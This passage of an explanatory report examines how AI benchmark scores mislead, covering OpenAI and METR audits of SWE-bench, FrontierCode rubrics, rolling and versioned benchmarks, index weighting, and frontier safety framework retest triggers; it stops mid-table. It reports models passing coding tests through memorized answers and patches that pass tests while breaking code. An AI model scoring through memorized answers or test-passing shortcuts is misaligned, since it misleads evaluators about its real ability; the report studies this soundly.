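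OpenAI's explanations of bad results in these tests resemble the weaker rule. In May, it described a drop in the emotional-reliance score as not statistically significant. According to the August card, the share of acceptable replies was 98.7% for the previous model and 96.5% for GPT-5.5 Instant, so the share of unacceptable replies rose from 1.3% to 3.5%. In August, the self-harm score for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop that tripled the share of unacceptable replies. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in live tests and would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

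OpenAI may be right that ordinary users faced no greater risk, because it built the offline tests from cases that its models handled badly. But it didn't say how large an increase the live tests could rule out. If undesirable responses about self-harm occur in one conversation in 10,000, a test group of 20,000 conversations would contain two on average. Doubling the rate would raise the average to four, and chance could easily hide that difference. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

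## SWE-bench: checking a coding score against audits and maintainers

Code, unlike conversation, can be tested by running it. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source software project and runs the project's own tests on the model's solution. The primary metric is the percentage of tasks on which all the tests pass. Flattery can't raise this score as it raised GPT-4o's user ratings, but some correct solutions fail the tests, and project maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass.

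### Two sets of tests

The SWE-bench tasks come from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A user reports a problem, called an issue, and a developer proposes a change to the code, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Each task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change, or patch.

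OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch, neither of which the model sees. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. The PASS_TO_PASS tests, or regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, so a failure means the model has broken something that used to work.

In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The FAIL_TO_PASS test runs the function on this expression and checks the result. If a patch fixes the crash but breaks the way SymPy handles other expressions, it should fail a regression test and receive no credit. The regression tests act as a guardrail because fixing the issue cannot make up for failing one of them. But they cover only behaviour that the project's developers had already written tests for.

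### From 1,699 tasks to 500

Developers wrote these tests to check one pull request, so the tests sometimes depend on details missing from the issue. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required the function to display a warning with the exact wording that developers had settled on while discussing the pull request. A model that saw only the issue had almost no chance of passing.

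OpenAI had 93 Python developers look for such problems in a random sample of 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. It kept as many tasks as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

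GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. The new set had a larger share of quick tasks, which explains some of the increase. But OpenAI also found higher success rates among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible tasks.

The filter did much less to catch tests that were too easy to pass, because both ratings concerned the risk that valid solutions might fail. A developer who noticed that a bad solution might pass could report it only in an optional comment.

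### OpenAI's audit of the tasks models failed

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The slowdown served as an informal retest trigger by raising the question of whether the remaining failures were due to model limitations or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

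The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for features the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had various other problems.

One task with a narrow test comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human developer happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function by that name. A model that solves the problem without using that name fails before the tests can check its work.

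The original pull request for one SymPy task fixed three separate issues with a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The task's tests are wide because they check all three issues, while the description covers only one, a missing solution of zero. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that were hard for o3, and those tasks were more likely than the rest to be faulty. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

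With 82 tasks that are nearly impossible to pass fairly, a very capable model should score about 84%. Yet Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June. At that score, the model failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It might have guessed the unstated requirements from each project's conventions or remembered the answers.

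### Probing for memorized answers

OpenAI had already seen signs of memorization in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

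To look for contamination more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task description, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce memorized details of the task. GPT-5 could change its approach after each reply. A judging model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer to the other model.

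All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the fix for a Django login function after seeing part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a developer had changed in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only its identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix after persistent questioning might also have been able to write it without having seen it. OpenAI does report that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

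Models can also look up an answer during the test, since the human fix is public and may be in the project's later history. Epoch AI therefore blocks network access and deletes all history after the date of the issue. These measures can't remove anything a model learned in training.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It had some commercial interest in doing so, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, but the examples it published are specific enough for others to check.

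### SWE-bench Pro lasted five months as the replacement

In the same post, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The questioning procedure had found less contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in July 2026, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each of these by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI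 put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

Some faults, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements, had also appeared in SWE-bench Verified. Others were misleading instructions and low-coverage tests, which check too little to catch incomplete solutions. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in 4.1%.

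Even the engineers may have undercounted it, because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. A wrongly accepted solution is easier to overlook than a wrongly rejected one, because it appears as an ordinary pass rather than a failure that someone can investigate.

### METR's audit of the patches that passed

Passing the tests is a proxy for writing a patch that the project could use. In March 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an outcome audit of this proxy. It recruited four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, covering 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would for a real pull request. METR did not tell them whether a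 person or an AI had written each patch.

Maintainers differ in strictness and may reject good work. To estimate this effect, METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a score of 100% would mean the maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human ones.

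Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and the maintainers would accept 24 of those patches. Its raw acceptance rate is 24%, which is 36 points below its test score. Dividing 24% by 68% gives an adjusted rate of 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points.

The real results were similar. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness with human work, their acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

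The standard error understates the uncertainty in the adjustment because METR did not include the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. In the example, this would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to fussy maintainers, though its exact size is uncertain.

Many rejections were about code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models, a difference that a pass-or-fail test can't detect. But some patches failed to fix the issue, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Those patches had passed all the regression tests, so the benchmark's built-in guardrail had failed to detect the damage.

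METR also converted the results into a task length, meaning how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers it well established that the tests overstate this length, but the exact times are less reliable because most of the tasks are short.

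The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with a gap that is growing, shrinking or staying the same.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human developer usually would, and better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models because maintainers often require tests. The gap may be different for the much stronger models released since the study.

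### Why the audits point in opposite directions

OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified was too strict, and METR found that it was too lenient. Both can be right, because OpenAI looked at tasks that a model had often failed, while METR looked mainly at patches that had passed. The following invented results for 100 patches show how the two errors can occur together:

| | Good enough to merge | Not good enough |
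|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 30 | 30 |
| Fails the tests | 6 | 34 |

In this example, the automated score is 60%, but only 36 of the 100 patches should pass, so the score is 24 points too high. An auditor who examines only the 40 failures will find six good patches that the tests rejected, and might conclude that the score is too low. Examining only the 60 passes reveals 30 bad patches and leads to the opposite conclusion. Auditors have to examine both groups to tell how far off the score is.

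The two organizations also had different standards. OpenAI asked whether the tests would reject working code, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge the patch. A patch that works but ignores the project's conventions would meet OpenAI's standard but not METR's. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a coding benchmark should measure, and reviewing more patches won't resolve that.

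METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found valid patches for only one issue. This rate is much lower than OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things, since a test can be unfair in principle even when the patch it rejected was bad. METR's sample was also small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

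The July audit of SWE-bench Pro looked for both kinds of error and found both. Correcting only one can make the other worse, much as training a model to refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse more harmless ones. For example, deleting the check that depends on `get_annotation` would make the Pylint test less strict, but a patch that does nothing useful might then pass.

### FrontierCode: a rubric with limits built in

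OpenAI ended its second audit by calling for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had released one the month before. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The benchmark aims to measure whether a maintainer would merge the model's patch, the question METR had asked maintainers directly.

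For each task, a maintainer writes a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Others cover qualities such as readability, and failing them would not usually stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

Suppose a rubric has four criteria:

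| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | Yes | 5 | met | met |
| Changes only the relevant files | Yes | 2 | met | failed |
| Is easy to read | No | 2 | failed | met |
| Follows naming conventions | No | 1 | met | met |
| **Score** | | | **80%** | **0%** |

A plain weighted sum would give both patches 80%. With blockers, patch B scores 0% because it changed files it should have left alone. The rubric combines a composite score with guardrails.

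An average score from this system can be ambiguous. A model might average 45% because half of its patches pass and earn 90% each, or because all of them pass and earn 45% each. Cognition therefore also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocker.

Several features address faults that the audits found. If a patch gives a function an unexpected name, a language model can adapt the tests to match, which would help in a case like the Pylint task. Some criteria limit which files a patch may change or how long it may be. Another method runs the tests that the model wrote on the original, broken code. They should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

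The maintainers also try to game their own rubrics, which is the "pre-gaming" that Manheim recommends. Each one writes a deliberately bad patch and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid but unusual patch to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors compared with SWE-bench Pro, but in one place they describe this as a reduction in the rate of wrongly accepted patches, and in another they include wrongly rejected patches too.

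Some of the maintainers' choices about what counts as a blocker are debatable. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and an older method for the rest. The output was the same, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would not have affected the remaining lines. A maintainer could reasonably object to the patch, but a user who only wanted the warnings to work could reasonably object to failing it.

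### The current version of FrontierCode

Cognition released the current version in October 2026. According to *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks come from 55% more projects than before, have 43% more blockers and require larger code changes. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a model should be able to work out for itself. For example, if a task describes a bug that also exists in a closely related part of the code, a thorough model fixes it in both places.

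Thoroughness criteria and the wide tests that OpenAI criticized both check for things the instructions don't mention. They differ in whether the model could reasonably have inferred those things. The description of the SymPy task gave no hint of the other two issues, whereas a careful model can find a duplicate of the reported bug in the code. Deciding which unstated requirements are fair takes judgment, which is a good reason to have maintainers write the criteria.

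The latest scores, with those from the previous version where available, are:

| | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | not listed |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

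*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the figures for Fable 5.2 and Carbon from Anthropic's launch comparison in November. Fable 5.2 ran at very high reasoning effort and Carbon at medium, so the gap between them may partly reflect the settings.

Each blocker added in version 2.0, like each guardrail added to an A/B test, is another chance to fail, so the lower scores don't mean that the models got worse. The new version also separates models much more clearly, with the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 growing from about 10 points to 28.

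Cognition also reports the average cost of an attempt, which is a useful counter-metric because spending more on computing can often raise a model's score. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at maximum effort for almost the same score. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting below.

A company that sells a coding agent has an interest in how coding benchmarks rank models. Cognition runs Claude models in its coding agent, Devin, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) includes praise for Fable 5 from Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators. Outsiders can't easily rule out bias in the rankings because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, though none of this shows that the rankings are biased. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*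 page takes its results from Cognition's data and labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

Secrecy thus protects FrontierCode from one of SWE-bench's problems but makes others harder to find. OpenAI and METR could examine SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests were public. A similar audit of FrontierCode would need Cognition's cooperation. The most informative audit would be a blind review like METR's, with maintainers who did not help write the rubrics judging a sample of passing patches.

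### No leaderboard without an audit trail

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, proposes that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. It gives the hypothetical example of an engineering director who reorganizes a team around a model after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation. The presentation doesn't mention that the model may have seen some of the answers in training or that the tests check for unstated requirements.

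The publisher would release an audit trail with the score, showing how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed and how much uncertainty remained. It would also list hidden requirements, such as the function name in the Pylint task, and describe the precautions against contamination. If some tasks were more trustworthy than the rest, the publisher would report a second score for those tasks alone.

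The second score would have been especially useful for SWE-bench Pro. Suppose a model solves 585 of the 731 public tasks, or 80%, and 249 tasks are broken. Its score on the other 482 tasks would be 88% (425 solved) if it passed 160 of the broken ones, but 76% (365 solved) if it passed 220. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task, so readers can't do this calculation for real models.

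Developers already disclose some of this information in footnotes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorization in a note beside the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic made a similar disclosure with Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies kept their headline scores. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as "Expert-SWE", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without saying what the test contained or how it was checked.

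If designers publish all the hidden requirements in an audit trail, developers can train models to meet them, and the list may end up in training data. For a private benchmark such as FrontierCode, an independent auditor could instead inspect the tasks in confidence and publish only totals and the second score.

A thorough audit trail could also miss the problem that METR found. The 2024 filter involved 93 developers and three ratings per task, but the ratings covered only unfair failures. An audit trail should therefore include a review of a random sample of passes as well as failures, with the error rate for each.

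## Rolling and versioned benchmarks: replacing the test on a schedule

OpenAI gave up two coding benchmarks within six months because audits had found them faulty. Some test makers plan to replace questions before an audit finds faults, which revalidates the benchmark rather than the model. LiveCodeBench and LiveBench use a rolling design, adding dated questions so that testers can score a model only on questions newer than its training data. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score, is reissued in numbered versions, each with a changed set of tests. The rolling design mainly addresses contamination, while the versioned design can also address saturation, where top models score so near the ceiling that a test no longer separates them.

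### Dated questions in LiveCodeBench and LiveBench

LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues published in 2024, takes problems from the programming-contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared. A problem published in October can't be in training data that ends in August. Testers can compare a model's success on problems published before and after its training cutoff, and a sharp drop after the cutoff suggests the model memorized some of the earlier problems.

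Jain and colleagues found the clearest fall in scores among DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding models. The base version solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, shortly before DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's LeetCode scores also fell around its stated training cutoff in autumn 2023. Scores on problems from the other sites changed much less from month to month, so LeetCode solutions in particular had probably entered the training data.

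New problems may also be harder than old ones, so a tester needs a second model that can't have seen either set. Suppose model A solves 60% of the problems from before its training cutoff and 38% of the later ones. Model B, whose training data ended before any of the problems appeared, solves 50% and 44%. B's 6-point drop reflects difficulty, so the estimated effect of contamination is the remaining 16 points of A's 22-point drop. This estimate assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

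The newest models also have the fewest usable questions. LiveCodeBench's sixth release added 175 problems covering about three months. At that rate, a model tested two months after its training cutoff would have fewer than 120 usable problems, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about nine points.

LiveBench, which Colin White and colleagues released in 2024, applies the idea to mathematics, reasoning, language and other subjects as well as coding. It draws on recent competitions, papers and news articles. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and to keep the newest ones private for a while. The paper's title first described the benchmark as "contamination-free" and later as "contamination-limited". The later term is more accurate because a new question can closely resemble an old one.

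LiveCodeBench's sixth release includes problems up to April 2025, and it is unclear whether the team has added more since. LiveBench was still replacing questions in late 2025, but it is unclear how regularly it has done so in 2026. If nobody updates a benchmark with dated questions, it becomes an ordinary fixed benchmark within a model generation or two.

Adding new questions doesn't prevent saturation either, because contest organizers write problems for human contestants and have no reason to make them harder as models improve. Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench from its index in January 2026, along with a general-knowledge exam and a mathematics competition. VentureBeat described the overhaul as a response to tests becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve.

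### The Artificial Analysis index up to version 5

The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes shows how quickly the set of tests has changed in 2026:

| Version | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual questions), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, older versions of the two added tests |
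| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3, September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

None of the ten tests in version 3, from September 2025, remains in version 5 in its original form. Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench have revised successors.

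Artificial Analysis (2026) says it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June and GPQA Diamond in September because they no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. Its other reasons are that the newer tests are closer to real work and that more of them are private. Tests with secret questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in version 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

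SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark in which OpenAI found about 30% of tasks broken, was never part of the Intelligence Index, although *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that a newer coding test, DeepSWE, replaced it both there and in a separate index for coding agents. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that the company removed it only from the coding-agent index, in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's audit. The history doesn't include a reason. FrontierCode then replaced DeepSWE in October, so the coding-agent index used three different software-engineering tests in six months.

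New versions have changed the rankings as well as the scores. On version 3, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first place at 73, according to Aigazine. On version 4.0, the top models scored about 50, and Gemini 3 Pro came third. In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second. When version 5 came out a month later, Opus 5.5 still led, with 58, but GPT-6 Astra had replaced Sonnet 5.5 in second place, with 57.

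The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download now or will be able to soon) grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. The new tests could account for the whole difference, so the two figures alone don't show that open models fell behind in October.

### When to replace a test

Artificial Analysis gave no figure for how saturated IFBench or GPQA Diamond had become. A publisher could instead announce a rule in advance, for example that it will replace any test on which the five best models average 90%. This would keep developers from arguing for the timing that suits them, such as a company that wants to keep an old test it leads on, or a rival that wants the test dropped.

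A trigger based on raw scores can fail if the test contains errors. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics test. The best score a model could fairly earn was therefore about 57%, and a 90% trigger would never have fired. Epoch AI rescales such scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%, which is possible only after the errors have been found. A 90% trigger would then fire at a raw score of about 51%.

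Another option is to watch the spread of scores instead of their level. IFBench has 294 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. If the five best models are within two points of each other, their scores are weak evidence of which is best.

A publisher can also retire individual questions. For version 5, Artificial Analysis cut 30 of the 70 questions in the new version of CritPt because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40, and would score 84% on all 70 if it solved the other 30 every time. Removing questions that every model solves widens the score gaps between models, in this case by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75, so an 11-point lead on the 40 questions would be about 6 points on all 70.

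### Linking the old scores to the new

When the set of tests changes, old and new scores are no longer on the same scale. Statistical agencies have the same problem when they change the basket of goods in a price index, and they often solve it by chain-linking. To do the same, a benchmark's publisher first needs an overlap period in which it runs the same models on both sets of tests.

Suppose a model scores 60 on the old test set and 45 on the new one. The link factor is 60/45, or about 1.33. If a later model takes only the new set and scores 54, its score on the old scale is 54 × 60/45, or 72. The publisher can then plot 60 and 72 on one continuous line.

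This assumes that every model would lose the same proportion of its score on the new tests, which is hard to justify because publishers usually change the tests to measure something different. Multiplying is also somewhat arbitrary. The first model lost 15 points, so adding 15 points to the newer model's score would give 69 instead of 72. Multiplying can produce impossible scores, since a perfect score on the new tests would become 133.

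Artificial Analysis's own scores allow a check. The version 4.0 scores below come from a copy of the ranking on lmlearning.cn, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The version 4.1.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and from Willison for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Versions | Old score | New score | Link factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
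| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 61 | 56 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 60 | 55 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 to 4.1 | 57 | 46 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 63 | 51 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 52 | 38 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.1.1 to 4.3 | 53 | 36 | 1.47 |

The factors differ by far more than rounding can explain. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points on version 4.3. Converted to the version 4.1.1 scale, that score would be 65 using the factor from Claude Opus 5, 73 using Luna's and 78 using DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Averaging the factors of many models would make the result less dependent on any one of them, but the average would still be wrong for most models. Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro also swapped places between versions, which no single factor can reproduce because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

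*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a more flexible approach that estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. It resembles the item response theory that exam designers use. A model's score on a test rises roughly linearly with its ability, but stays near 0% when the test is far too hard and near 100% when it is far too easy. If two models do equally well on one test and only one of them has taken a second, the method can still estimate the other's score on the second test. It needs many overlapping results, but no single model has to link the versions.

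Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses this method. Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, launched with version 5, also uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. These scales handle a change of tests much better than a link factor does, but a single ability score can't show that a model is strong at science questions and weak at long office tasks. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell 11 points from version 4.0 to version 4.1, which gave more weight to such tasks, and a single scale would average out that kind of difference.

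Changing the set of benchmarks can shift the measured distances between models even when their ranking stays stable. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to measure how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI falls. With all the benchmarks included, the price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure, because the distances between models had changed. That difference matters to economists and forecasters, though a buyer choosing the best model could ignore it.

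Publishers can sometimes correct a benchmark without breaking comparability with earlier results. When Terminal-Bench's makers corrected the programs that grade its tasks, Artificial Analysis applied the new graders to answers it had already saved. The tasks hadn't changed, so the rescored results remained comparable with new ones. Regrading can fix scoring errors, but it can't make an easy test harder.

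### Sunset clauses

A saturation trigger can detect only the kind of decay its designer expected. For example, a 90% trigger would not have fired on SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's audit found faulty tasks in the benchmark.

Gasser and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluation frameworks carry sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless somebody decides to renew it. If SWE-bench Verified had expired after a year, its users would have had to justify keeping it while its scores still looked healthy. With a trigger, the test stays by default, and anyone who doubts it has to make the case for change, whereas a sunset clause puts that burden on the people who want to keep it.

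Gasser and colleagues also want reviewers to study why a measure decayed. The cause determines what the replacement should look like. If models have memorized the answers, fresh questions of the same kind may be enough. If the test has become too easy, it needs harder questions, and if the grading is wrong, fresh questions graded in the same way will have the same fault. OpenAI ran into this problem when it replaced SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which was less contaminated but had some of the same grading faults. By this standard, the entry recording the removal of SWE-bench Pro from the coding-agent index has too little detail for other test makers to learn anything from it.

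Fixed expiry dates have drawbacks too. Good tests may expire along with bad ones, and reviewers who face renewals every year may start approving them without much thought. The right interval also depends on the test. MLPerf could keep using Llama 2 70B for years because matching the reference version doesn't get easier as newer models appear. A test of leading models' knowledge may need a review every few months.

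### Who chooses the next test

Replacing tests frequently also requires a steady supply of good ones. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful tests at the frontier. A publisher facing a deadline to replace a test may therefore choose a new one that is not very good.

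The publisher also has a lot of discretion over the index's tests, their weights and when they change. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the index in June, at 20%. Artificial Analysis cut this to 10% in September and removed the test in October. When it released version 4.2, the company said it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through recent major launches (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That seems sensible, since changing tests in the same week as a launch would make the new model hard to compare with older ones, but outsiders can't tell in advance when the company will apply this policy.

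These decisions can determine which company comes first. Six models lead the nine tests in version 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point overall. Opus 5.5 is ahead by 4 points on FrontierCode, and Astra is ahead by 4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each of these two tests has a weight of 15%. If Artificial Analysis had left out FrontierCode and given its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science, the difference between the two models would have shifted by 1.2 points in Astra's favour, more than the published one-point gap.

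Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and the scores on each test, so anyone can redo this calculation with other weights. Checking the tests is harder, because the company keeps most of the questions private in its own two, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of version 5. It has released sample tasks from one and a subset of the other, so outsiders can look for faulty questions in those but can't confirm that the private ones are equally sound.

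## Frontier safety frameworks: what triggers a new round of testing

Test makers such as Artificial Analysis decide when to replace a test, but the largest AI developers also have to decide when to repeat one, because a harmless model may have a much more capable successor within months. They set out their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests its most advanced models for dangerous abilities and which safeguards it adopts when it finds them.

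### From test results to safeguards

A framework starts with capability thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical or biological weapons. Nobody can test this directly, so developers use proxies, such as questions about laboratory work or trials that compare beginners with and without the model's help. If a model crosses the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer adds safeguards, which typically include filters on the model's answers, restrictions on who can use it, and stronger protection of its weights against theft.

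Because developers test models at intervals, they have to act before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose a score of 80% on a laboratory test would mean real danger, and the best models gain five points a month. A developer that tests every six months should start adding safeguards at 50%, since a model just below that score could have a successor near 80% by the next round. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the same 30-point margin covers only three months. Google DeepMind calls this lower score an alert threshold, and its framework allows for more frequent tests if progress speeds up.

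### Retest triggers in four frameworks

The table compares three company frameworks with the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | What triggers a new assessment | Longest interval | Outside review | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
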